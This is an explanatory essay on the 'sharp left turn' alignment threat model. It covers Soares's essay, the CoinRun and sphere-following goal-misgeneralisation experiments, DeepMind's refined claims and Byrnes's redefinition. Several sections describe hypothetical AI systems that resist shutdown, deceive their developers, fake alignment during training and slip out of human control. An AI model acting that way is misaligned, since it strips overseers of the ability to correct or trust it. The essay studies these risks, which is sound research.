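# Sharp left turns and breakthrough capabilities: what the terms mean and what they assume

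## The ideas needed to follow the debate

A sharp left turn is a predicted transition in which an AI system's capabilities generalise far outside its training but its alignment, the degree to which it aims at what its developers intend, does not. The name comes from Nate Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. The definition on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, requires that the system's alignment held at earlier stages of training, so a system that was never aligned would not qualify.

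A breakthrough capability is an ability that is nearly absent in smaller or earlier models and appears abruptly as scale or training grows. Three-digit addition is a common example. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got such sums right less than 1% of the time, while a model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time and one with 175 billion 80% of the time. The team behind BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, gave tasks a "breakthroughness" score, which measures this kind of jump (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025).

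In a sharp left turn, a system's capabilities would generalize to new domains but its alignment would not. A breakthrough capability is one where performance rises suddenly as models get larger or train for longer. Anyone with test scores from a series of models can plot that rise without knowing the models' goals, which hardly matter for a task like addition.

### Training, generalisation and distribution shift

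Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its abilities into it line by line. They start with a mathematical function whose parameters have random values, then adjust those values by a procedure called gradient descent. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an introductory course, breaks the procedure into four steps. The training program calculates the loss, a number for how wrong the model's outputs are, works out which direction of change in the parameters would reduce it, moves them a small amount in that direction, and repeats these steps until the loss no longer falls.

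The course's example is a model with two parameters that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight. Gradient descent sets the parameters to 35.94 and −5.44, so the model predicts 35.94 miles per gallon minus 5.44 for every thousand pounds of weight, or about 19.6 for a 3,000-pound car. The second parameter is negative because that lowered the error, not because anyone programmed in the fact that heavy cars burn more fuel.

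A large language model has billions or trillions of parameters where the car model has two, and its main stage of training reduces its error in predicting the next word of a text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that trained models learn facts such as "apples grow on trees" without programmers entering them. Developers test the model after training to find out what it can do. Many systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe training on prediction first, then reinforcement learning with a reward that reflects human feedback.

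All of this improves performance on the examples that training contains. A model generalises when it performs or behaves as trained in situations that training did not cover. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with two students who prepare for an exam by working through old papers. One memorises every answer. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets about 90% right. The memoriser scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but she may freeze if the questions are new, while the other student may well still get 90%.

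The textbook distinguishes training error, the average error on the examples used in training, from generalisation error, the average error over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. Developers can't calculate generalisation error exactly, so they estimate it on a test set of examples held back from training. They need a test set because a large enough network can fit even randomly assigned answers perfectly, so a low training error alone doesn't show whether the network has memorised the answers or learned a pattern that applies to new examples.

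The estimate depends on the data coming "from the same source". A distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the everyday example of soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States. A person or translation program that learned the name in one region will get it wrong in another. Its AI example is a medical test. A model could separate sick volunteers from healthy ones almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, all unrelated to the disease. Sick and healthy patients in a clinic were unlikely to differ in these ways, so a model that relied on those differences would have been no use there.

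According to the textbook, a good test score is no evidence of how a system will perform after the situation changes, unless one adds an assumption about how the old and new situations are related. Much of the argument over the sharp left turn is about which assumption to add.

### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and alignment is the degree to which it aims at what its developers intend. An accountant who embezzles skilfully is capable but poorly aligned with their employer, while a devoted trainee who cannot add is well aligned but not very capable.

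These definitions use words like "tries" and "aims", which are awkward for a neural network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers replacements that refer only to behaviour. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. The paper calls this definition provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if an observer can view what it does, without further tuning, as doing that task well. Neither definition requires the model to represent the goal or desire it. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

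An experiment with a video game shows why that last point matters most for what follows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall. After the agent became good at the game, the experimenters put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as before.

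The reward was correct throughout, and the agent did well in training. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores on every training level, so no one could tell from the scores which goal it had learned. The failure left some doubt too, because "go to the tall wall" would also have explained it, and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before settling on "go right". When they trained agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, the two goals earned different scores on those levels, and far more of the agents went for the coin.

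Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the same network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which one a developer ends up with depends on the kinds of solution that the network and the training method tend to produce, and partly on chance, such as the random values the parameters start with. So a test passed in training shows that the system behaves well in those situations, but not why it does.

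Four more terms come up throughout the literature.

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Soares counts making an advanced system corrigible, low-impact and conservative among the core challenges of alignment.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success at passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who carry many of the same genes. An aunt increases her own fitness by helping her nephews survive to have children. The term comes up because natural selection favours genes that raise fitness, somewhat as gradient descent favours parameters that lower the loss, yet people mostly pursue other things. Langosco and colleagues give food and love as examples.

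Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The period can be any length, so writers specify a "fast" or "slow" takeoff.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do more of the work of building the next ones. Ngo and colleagues list early forms of it, in which developers use machine learning to write code, design chips and find new algorithms. Recursive self-improvement is easy to confuse with the sharp left turn, but Soares regards it as one possible cause of a sharp left turn, not as part of the term's meaning.

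### The four combinations

Capability and alignment are separate, so either can survive a distribution shift or fail under it. For example, a company might train a robot to tidy private homes where the residents all want clear surfaces. In those homes, "do what the people here want" and "clear every surface" required the same behavior. A hospital might then buy the robot.

| | Alignment generalises | Alignment does not generalise |
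|---|---|---|
| **Capability generalises** | The robot finds its way around the wards, tidies what the staff want tidied, and leaves the medicines and call buttons by the beds. | The robot finds its way around the wards and efficiently clears every bedside table, medicines and call buttons included. When a nurse blocks one door it uses another. |
| **Capability does not generalise** | The robot sets out to do what the staff want, but it cannot work the heavy doors and drops the trays it picks up. | The robot sets out to clear the bedside tables of everything, but gets stuck against the first bed rail. |

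Shah and colleagues describe a real agent that shows two of these outcomes but not a third. It moves around a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the start. During training, a second player, an expert, visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a player that always took a wrong order, the agent moved as skilfully as before but followed its new partner from one penalty to the next. It could observe the penalties, so if its alignment had generalised too, it would have stopped following and searched for the right order itself.

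The outcome with the misleading partner is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Two slightly different definitions are in use. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward; in the second, it is a "device" that runs through fixed behaviour with no aim. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent scores badly in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise, they class the case as a failure of capability.

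*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that observers often cannot tell goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability. The cases in the bottom row of the table are even harder to tell apart. A robot jammed against a bed rail looks much the same whether it was on its way to help the nurse or to take the medicines, so an observer who sees only incompetence learns little about alignment.

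Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is the one of the four that worries writers on the sharp left turn. An incompetent system can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The sphere agent shows the difference on a small scale. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still or wandering at random, but following the wrong partner took its score well below zero.

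Making a system more capable does not correct a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two separate parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions reduce the mistakes that come from poor prediction, but if the scoring is wrong, they can make the system's behaviour worse, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong result.

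## What Soares meant by a sharp left turn

Nate Soares named the sharp left turn while he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His essay appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, whose topic page *Sharp Left Turn* dates it to 15 June 2022. Soares opens by warning that he had cut the text from a longer piece with Rob Bensinger's help, wasn't very happy with it, and was publishing it on the theory that it was better than nothing. Several steps of the argument take up only a sentence or two.

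The claim is slightly older than the name. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky from the same year, gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least the breadth of human ability) will kill everyone. Its 21st item ends with "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Soares's essay appears to be the first to call this a sharp left turn. He had already described something similar in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which responds to a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. There he expected a system's abilities to rise unevenly as its thinking got deeper and better. He argued that a system that does 90% of the reasoning needed to design a working nanomachine does not get 90% of the benefit of having one.

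Soares puts "sharp left turn" in quotation marks the first time he uses it and does not explain the metaphor. He later calls it a "hard left turn" and identifies it with the system "sliding into the capabilities well", which is another metaphor. He does not seem to have explained the image anywhere else. Idiom Atlas' *left turn* defines the everyday expression as an unexpected change from the way things seemed to be going. That meaning would suit his story, in which developers think everything is going well until things go wrong, but this is only a guess at why he chose the words.

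Soares also uses the phrase a little more narrowly than LessWrong's topic page, which includes the failure of alignment in the definition. In the essay, the turn is mainly the leap in capability, and Soares predicts that alignment will fail at that point. He writes of keeping a system "aligned through that sharp left turn", which would be a contradiction if the failure were part of the meaning. He makes the same distinction in a follow-up essay of July 2022, where the turn comes when a system slides into the well, and the failure of alignment to generalise is a separate fact about it. So a critic who says there will be no sharp left turn could mean either that no such leap is coming or that alignment will survive it.

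### The argument in five premises

Soares does not number his premises, but the essay contains five:

1. At some point, a team will build an AI system that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without training on its most skilled feats.
2. Good reasoning is an "attractor well", into which many different kinds of training lead.
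3. The well has a free parameter, which is what the system optimises for.
4. No comparably strong well pulls that parameter towards the goals its developers prefer.
5. A capable reasoner has incentives that work against the restraints it learned in training, such as accepting shutdown, and by default those incentives win.

If all five premises are true, a system can become far more capable while losing its earlier good behaviour. Soares gives reasons for the second and fifth, says very little in support of the third and fourth, and declines to argue at length for the first.

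Soares's premise is that an AI system will master new fields, which he calls "my guess for how AI progress goes". He has in mind a system skilled enough to threaten the world more or less singlehandedly. He argues that a mind can be good at things it was never selected to do, since humans landed on the Moon without first going through generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Yudkowsky adds that developers couldn't run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system that can build it must have carried over skills from tasks that are more practical to train on. He also thinks developers can't confine such skills to the tasks they approve of, since any method for driving red cars would also work for blue ones. These points help to show that a system with world-changing abilities would have generalised a long way, but not that anyone will build one.

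Soares often hears the objection that before a small team gets a system this powerful, a larger organisation, such as a government, would surely have a slightly weaker one and could use it to stop any single AI from taking control of the future. He replies that humans rose sharply above other animals, mentions three ways people dispute the comparison, and does not pursue the matter. He says that refusing to believe the hard problem exists is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That may be good advice to someone who already accepts the premise, but it gives a doubter no reason to accept it. He then states his conclusion, including the failure of alignment, and says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it".

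**The attractor well.** In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares thinks good reasoning is like this because many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and because those lessons have a simple logical structure behind them. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which govern what happens when four people pool their bags of apples and divide them between two.

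For example, a developer might train one system to play strategy games and another to find software bugs. Both will do better if they notice when a belief is wrong, break a large problem into smaller ones and check a plan before acting on it. If Soares is right, the two systems will think more alike as they improve, even though no one trained either on the other's task. Yudkowsky similarly believes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence exists at all, instead of only many unrelated special-purpose skills.

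The well also gives some support to the first premise. If it exists, developers who keep improving their systems should expect one to fall in eventually, whether or not they understand how. Soares thinks this is how natural selection found general intelligence without foresight. He adds that a system need not fall far, because people are much better than chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks though they are still rather poor reasoners by an absolute standard.

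In the comments under the essay, one reader doubted that the well exists. He had looked for firm foundations for good reasoning in probability theory, the scientific method and elsewhere, and found each candidate incomplete or paradoxical. This is evidence against the idea that the lessons have a simple logical structure. It is weaker evidence against the idea that different kinds of training teach similar lessons, since the same habits of thought could be useful in many tasks even if no tidy theory describes them.

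Soares does not say how gradient descent would carry a system into the well. A reviewer later offered a tentative account under the essay. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue certain goals. Gradient descent favours whatever raises performance, and a more coherent, goal-directed system may perform better than the loose collection. But the coherent system can do so with different goals, so training favours greater capability without favouring the preservation of the original goals. The reviewer says he has not worked on the problem and doesn't understand it well, so his account is best read as a possible mechanism.

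A free parameter is a quantity that a theory leaves open, not one of the parameters inside a model. Soares means that the well fixes how a system thinks but leaves open what it is trying to achieve. Two chemists could know the same facts and reason with equal skill, though one wants to make a medicine and the other a poison.

Soares states this without defending it. It is close to the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. MIRI says at the start of its list that it assumes readers know this thesis and why it is true, so anyone who doubts it needs an argument from elsewhere.

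Soares simply says that there is no comparable well for goals. In a footnote, he draws a comparison with people, who are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about spreading their genes. Yudkowsky separately argues that reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its goals.

The word "comparable" matters because human values could have a well of their own that is much smaller. A comment defending Soares likens capabilities to the Grand Canyon and alignment with human values to a teacup. Something that lands partway down the side of either one will roll the rest of the way in, but the teacup is a tiny target. The comment adds that a teacup carried down the side of the canyon is likely to break, so a system that starts out aligned could lose its alignment as it becomes more capable. Another commenter agrees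 that corrigibility generalises badly, but suspects that learning systems are drawn more strongly towards similar ways of weighing values against each other than towards capabilities. Neither commenter offers measurements, and Soares's argument depends on which of them is closer to the truth.

A system can do little to achieve its goal once its operators have switched it off. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal therefore gives a capable planner a reason to avoid shutdown, which Soares calls a "convergent instrumental incentive".

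Soares expects this incentive to override trained restraints, just as learning arithmetic overrides earlier mistakes in addition. Yudkowsky imagines training a system that is good at sums to answer, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might work on familiar problems, but he thinks it would very probably break on new ones, because the false answer conflicts with everything else the system has learned about numbers. In his view, accepting shutdown is a similar exception to the ordinary logic of pursuing a goal. He reports that MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. Their failure is some evidence that the problem is difficult, but it doesn't show that no such formula exists.

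The premise also assumes that a system good at reasoning will pursue goals consistently. Another commenter accepted that thinking accurately and pursuing goals coherently each have a logical structure, but asked why an AI would not learn the first long before the second. He wrote that someone before the industrial revolution could have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, so people who were about to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon be able to create enormous amounts of matter. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same, but making even a small amount of matter takes far too much energy. If an AI could become a superb scientist while its goals remained weak and inconsistent, it would have much less reason to resist shutdown, and people could use it for research in the meantime.

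### The OpenMind example

Soares thinks the failure of alignment to generalise underlies two problems he considers central: directing a capable AI towards a chosen objective, and making it corrigible. He illustrates both with a task he credits to Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great capability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct the system. Stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible, or else that it understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

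He then invents a company called OpenMind to show how developers might believe they had solved both problems. OpenMind trains a system in many video games and simulated worlds, and succeeds in teaching it to pursue an objective that the operators have described in English. To train for shutdown, the company designates certain game characters as operators and uses a range of methods to get the system to let them remove it from play. It also trains the system not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice in having a low impact on the world. Finally, it trains the system on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and finds that the system learns the right answers as easily as it learns anything else.

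OpenMind's staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they got lucky. Then one of the systems takes the turn.

| What OpenMind trains | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the operators' objective | The system seems easy to direct | The operators can no longer direct it |
| Accepting removal from a game | The system allows it | The system wants to avoid shutdown, and deceives people if that is useful |
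| Leaving the Minecraft landscape alone | The system holds back | The restraint gives way |
| Answering moral questions | The answers are as good as its other answers | Soares does not say |
| Not persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely | The training corrects the error | The correction still works |

The last row is the most informative because it is the only piece of training that Soares says will survive. Wishful thinking is bad for almost any plan, so a system in the well has its own reasons to avoid it, but accepting shutdown gets in the way of almost any plan. Even if OpenMind had taught both with equally good methods and equally good results in testing, Soares would still expect the system to keep avoiding wishful thinking and to stop accepting shutdown. He seems to think that a trained habit survives if it would help the system whatever its goal.

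The missing outcome for moral questions does little to weaken the argument, because a system could keep giving answers people approve of while doing something else, much as a dishonest employee can pass a test on the company's code of conduct.

The example resembles the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent kept its skill at the game but ran past the coin. The experimenters changed that agent's surroundings by moving the coin, whereas OpenMind's system changes its own situation by becoming more capable. Yudkowsky counts this alone as a drastic distribution shift, because a more intelligent system has more options in the world and more ways of thinking about them. For example, a system that can't prevent its removal from a game has never had to choose between accepting removal and successfully resisting it.

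The OpenMind story explains what Soares predicts and which kinds of training he would and would not trust. It is not evidence that the prediction is right, because OpenMind is fictional and Soares decides what happens to it.

### What Soares does not claim

In a footnote, Soares explains why a sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement. He means something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". Humans already have that, and they far outperform other animals even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to improve them recursively.

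A commenter replied that although individual humans can't improve themselves in this way, humanity did. Language let people work on a problem together, writing let them store knowledge outside their heads, and each advance helped to produce the next. If so, the human case is a weaker example of a turn without self-improvement than Soares suggests. It would still show that a turn can happen without any individual redesigning its own mind.

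Carlsmith had asked Soares about self-improvement in 2021. According to a summary of the reply, Soares thought that a dangerous system that had escaped control might become more frightening surprisingly quickly, partly because of recursive self-improvement. He didn't rule out earlier AI systems speeding up the development of AGI, but his expectations didn't rely strongly on it. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research would therefore make one route to a sharp left turn more plausible, but the other routes don't depend on it.

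Soares regards alignment as a normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat harder than physics in some respects and easier in others. He says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily hard in principle, and calls this one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views. Yudkowsky similarly says that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

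Soares is pessimistic for other reasons. He thinks almost nobody is working on the hardest parts of the problem. He also thinks people will have to master the problem before they have spent much time with AGI, because they are likely to kill themselves by accident within a few years of building it. In his notes on Carlsmith's report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 77%, and thought that was a little low. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5%.

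Soares considers it silly to seek provable guarantees of safety, and is willing to call an AGI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think the main difficulty is deciding which values an AI should have, because developers must first be able to aim it at anything at all.

Finally, he predicts that alignment will fail "by default", without technical solutions. He says a solution could either keep a system aligned through the turn or align it afterwards. The second kind would have to work on a system that, he says, may already be trying to deceive its developers.

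## How later writers redefined the sharp left turn

Soares left it unclear how much of his story someone has to accept to expect a sharp left turn. Two months after his essay, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to separate the story's parts in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022). They describe the result as a work in progress. A threat model is an account of how something could go badly wrong. Vika is the name Victoria Krakovna posts under.

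### The DeepMind version

The group makes three main claims and marks two more as optional:

- **Claim 1:** an AI system's capabilities generalise to many domains, including ones for which nobody optimised it.
- **Claim 1a (optional):** its capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** they generalise in an abrupt transition, not gradually.
- **Claim 2:** alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
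- **Claim 3:** humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

The argument includes Claim 1 because developers will not train a system directly to disempower humanity, so that ability would have to come from skills the system learned for other purposes.

The threat model doesn't depend on the optional claims, though they would make the situation more dangerous. For example, a system might become excellent at chemistry one year, programming the next and negotiation the year after, improving a little each month. Claims 1a and 1b would then be false, but the three main claims could still be true. "Sharp" is therefore a poor description of what this version requires, and smooth progress doesn't refute it.

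According to Claim 2, alignment would not only get harder but also require a different kind of technique, because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or has reached a level where the old techniques don't apply. For example, a company might check a coding model by having engineers read everything it writes. If the model starts writing ten times as much, the company can hire more engineers, but that won't help if the model starts writing code that no engineer understands.

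Claim 3 could come true if people don't notice the transition, either because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention. It could also come true if they notice but don't make enough progress on alignment in time, so the transition could last years. The threat therefore depends partly on people. The same AI could cause a disaster if its developers were racing each other, but not if they were able to stop and wait.

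### How capabilities could outrun training

Vika and colleagues suggest several ways capabilities could generalise far. In most of them, the system does useful thinking outside gradient descent, much as human culture changes outside genetic evolution, and faster.

**Learning outside gradient descent.** A system might find a better way to learn than having its parameters adjusted, such as writing documents to itself or searching for prompts that improve its performance. For example, a customer-service model could record which explanations customers understand and read its notes before each conversation. It would get better at the job without any change to its parameters, so an alignment method that works by changing parameters would not directly affect the notes. The group also lists suggestions from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, including that a model could search through options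 internally, reason about how to think better, or give work to other AI agents.

Gradient descent could find a general method for learning, which then replaces the separate rules of thumb the system had for each domain. A translation model might start with one set of rules for French and another for Spanish, and later acquire a method for working out any language from a few pages of text. It would then learn new languages much faster, including ones its developers never thought to test.

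**A sharp rise in memory or thinking time.** Developers might give a model a memory, and its knowledge might grow until it passes some critical point. They might also try to restrict its memory and fail, because what the model writes can affect what it reads later. For instance, a model that edits a company's internal handbook can find its own earlier conclusions there. An explanation of how to reason step by step could also teach the model a faster way to think, so that it does the equivalent of a week's thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's.

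A **capability overhang** is a set of skills that a system already has but cannot use until it gains one missing piece. It is the group's main explanation for an abrupt transition. Suppose a task requires ten skills, and the system's chance of success is the product of its reliability at each. With nine skills at 95% and one at 1%, it succeeds about 0.6% of the time. Raising the last skill to 95% increases its chance of success to about 60%, even though the other nine haven't improved.

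The group thinks the missing piece is most likely situational awareness, a system's understanding of its own place in the world and of how its developers train and use it. A model could know a lot about computer security and be good at planning without connecting either to the fact that it is a program on a particular company's servers. Once it makes the connection, it can use both in plans about its own situation. Another candidate is a better way of learning from low-quality data.

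The group compares an overhang to few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few worked examples in a prompt and the model then does a task it had seemed unable to do. The examples bring out an ability the model already had, without further training. This supports the idea that abilities can be hidden, but it is weaker support for a sharp left turn, because learning that a model can do one more kind of task doesn't show that it could master many fields.

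### Whether an aligned system would keep its goals

The same researchers used the term differently in a second post, about what developers could do if a sharp left turn were coming. They defined the turn as a possible rapid increase in capabilities, which added speed to the definition and dropped the failure of alignment.

Their plan is to find a system with good goals before the turn and rely on it to preserve them. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop that goal from changing, so a system with good goals should try to keep them. Soares treats this incentive as a danger, but the plan depends on it. The developers' techniques might then stop working during the turn without causing a disaster, because the system would be maintaining its own alignment.

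The system has to acquire good goals before situational awareness. If it has bad goals when it learns that it is in training, it may behave well only to get through training, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Developers would therefore watch for signs of each property and restart training if they appeared in the wrong order, or if a jump in capabilities seemed close and the system wasn't yet aligned. The proposal lists reasons it might fail: there may be far more deceptive systems than aligned ones, tools for examining a network's inner workings may not identify complex goals, and some restarts could discard an aligned system.

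Even a system with good goals would need the ability to protect them. Humans seem to have kept some values, such as relationships and social status, after they developed language and writing. The paper gives this example only limited weight, since those values may have lasted because selection continued to favour them, not because anyone tried to preserve them.

Claim 1a, that all of a system's capabilities generalise at once, is optional but matters a great deal here. If it is true, the system may only become able to think about its goals during the turn, when it is too late to protect them. The paper considers this ability more likely to come earlier, because predicting how your goals might change is easier than achieving them. Many people who are not especially good at planning can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A system with that much foresight might decline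 to go through the turn.

One commenter replied that the plan misses the main danger, which is that the system keeps its old goals but they stop producing what people want. The CoinRun agent, for example, could have preserved the goal "go right" perfectly and still run past the coin. Krakovna answered that she counts good generalisation as part of preserving a goal, and that a system which really wanted to be helpful would ask people for feedback when its understanding of the world changed. One author also conceded that the plan sets the problem aside by assuming an aligned system at the start. That leaves most of the difficulty in the first step. Another reader concluded that the idea of a sharp left turn makes little difference to what developers should do, because most of their work has to come before the turn.

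Krakovna later added a note to the first post saying that she still endorsed the list of claims, but now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader "consensus" threat model that DeepMind's researchers had drawn up. *Threat Model Literature Review*, which accompanied the broader model, sorts published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. One of its categories combines goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its developers measure success.

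The broader model keeps the claims that capabilities generalise far and that humans fail to intervene. It doesn't require generalisation to be simultaneous or abrupt, and Krakovna thinks it probably needs only a weaker form of Claim 2. In that form, some alignment techniques fail, perhaps because they don't detect deceptive reasoning, but they don't become fundamentally inadequate as systems become more powerful. Someone who rejects the sharp left turn because they expect techniques to keep working in principle could therefore still accept the broader model.

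### Byrnes and open-ended learning

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, redefines the term as the transition from AI that lacks open-ended autonomous learning to AI that has it. Open-ended autonomous learning is a system's ability to generate, judge and accumulate new knowledge without outside help. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data.

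Byrnes divides this kind of learning into three parts:

1. **Generation:** the learner produces new ideas.
2. **Selection:** it keeps the ideas that are true or useful and rejects the others.
3. **Open-ended accumulation:** it builds further ideas on the ones it has kept.

Some AI systems already did all this within narrow limits. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became extremely good at chess by playing a simulated game whose rules determine who has won. Similarly, an AI can use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to find out whether its proof is valid. But no program can reliably determine whether an AI's military strategy, business plan or theory of ethics is good.

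People can make some progress in such fields because they have what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. He thinks discernment can itself improve with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. This is part of his disagreement with Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn, who suggested that an AI would have to gather new data very quickly to race ahead of human science. Byrnes replies that researchers need discernment to decide which data to collect and how to interpret them, and that some researchers learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

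He also considers the objection that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made hardly any progress in fifty years. He thinks this is partly true but greatly overstated. If the objection is largely right, an AI with human-like discernment might advance quickly only in fields where it can test its ideas, so its open-ended learning would extend to fewer fields than he expects.

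In January 2025, Byrnes held that the turn had not begun because publicly available models did not have all three parts to any significant degree. He accepted that they had some discernment. A model could notice a mistake halfway through a problem, but it couldn't remove the mistaken belief from its permanent knowledge as a person can. The correction lasted only while it stayed in the context window, the text a model can consider at one time. Developers could teach the model something lasting by training it again, but then the learning depended on them.

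His version differs from recursive self-improvement because the AI could become far more capable by learning, while keeping the same design. Human brains are likewise much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run and suggests it might take a couple of years, though he fears that people will waste the time. The transition could come from a major new algorithm or a smaller change in training, but he doubts that simply scaling up the methods of early 2025 would produce it.

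His definition doesn't include the failure of alignment, but he explains why it might follow. An AI that keeps making discoveries creates its own distribution shift, because each discovery gives it options that its developers never tested. He is inclined to doubt that its good behaviour would last, though he doesn't treat failure as certain.

### Whether the AI researchers of 2026 qualify

AI systems that do scientific research are a natural test of this definition. Several now attempt the whole process, including the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments in code, writes a paper and has another model review it.

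They partly meet the first condition. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), nine human reviewers scored 33 papers by one such system and judged them on a par with accepted human papers. But with most of these systems, a person still chooses the question or the dataset. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can originate hypotheses, likewise finds that most of the progress has been in carrying out research. The initial idea still comes largely from people, who supply it themselves, write it into the task or choose among the model's suggestions.

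Selecting meaningful results is a bigger problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project that screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 wrong answers, but finding the 13 meaningful solutions among the 63 correct ones would still have required what Byrnes calls discernment. In another project, a system collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. Experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one result later turned out to be already known.

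*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls open-endedness the most difficult frontier, because it requires ways of recognising what is new and important. People generally set the goals and define the measurements for present systems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI does best on problems that people have already stated well, and recommends using it as a collaborator while humans keep at least one part of the work, such as choosing the problem or interpreting the results. The latter is a position paper, so the Erdős figures are better evidence, but both suggest that people still do much of the selecting.

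Accumulation is the most disputed condition. Researchers usually discuss it as continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its developers finish training it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

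One approach to continual learning is to let models keep written notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 because newer models make better use of their notes, but it describes one model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up an irrelevant note. In a discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes denies that such notes amount to "real" continual learning. He also doubts that training a model on its own conclusions would solve the problem, because the model might lock in its mistakes and then build on them.

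Researchers might settle this with a version of the locked building. They could leave an AI system alone with a fixed supply of data and computing power, and see whether it kept making discoveries that depended on its earlier ones. If notes were enough for that, it would matter little whether they counted as "real" learning.

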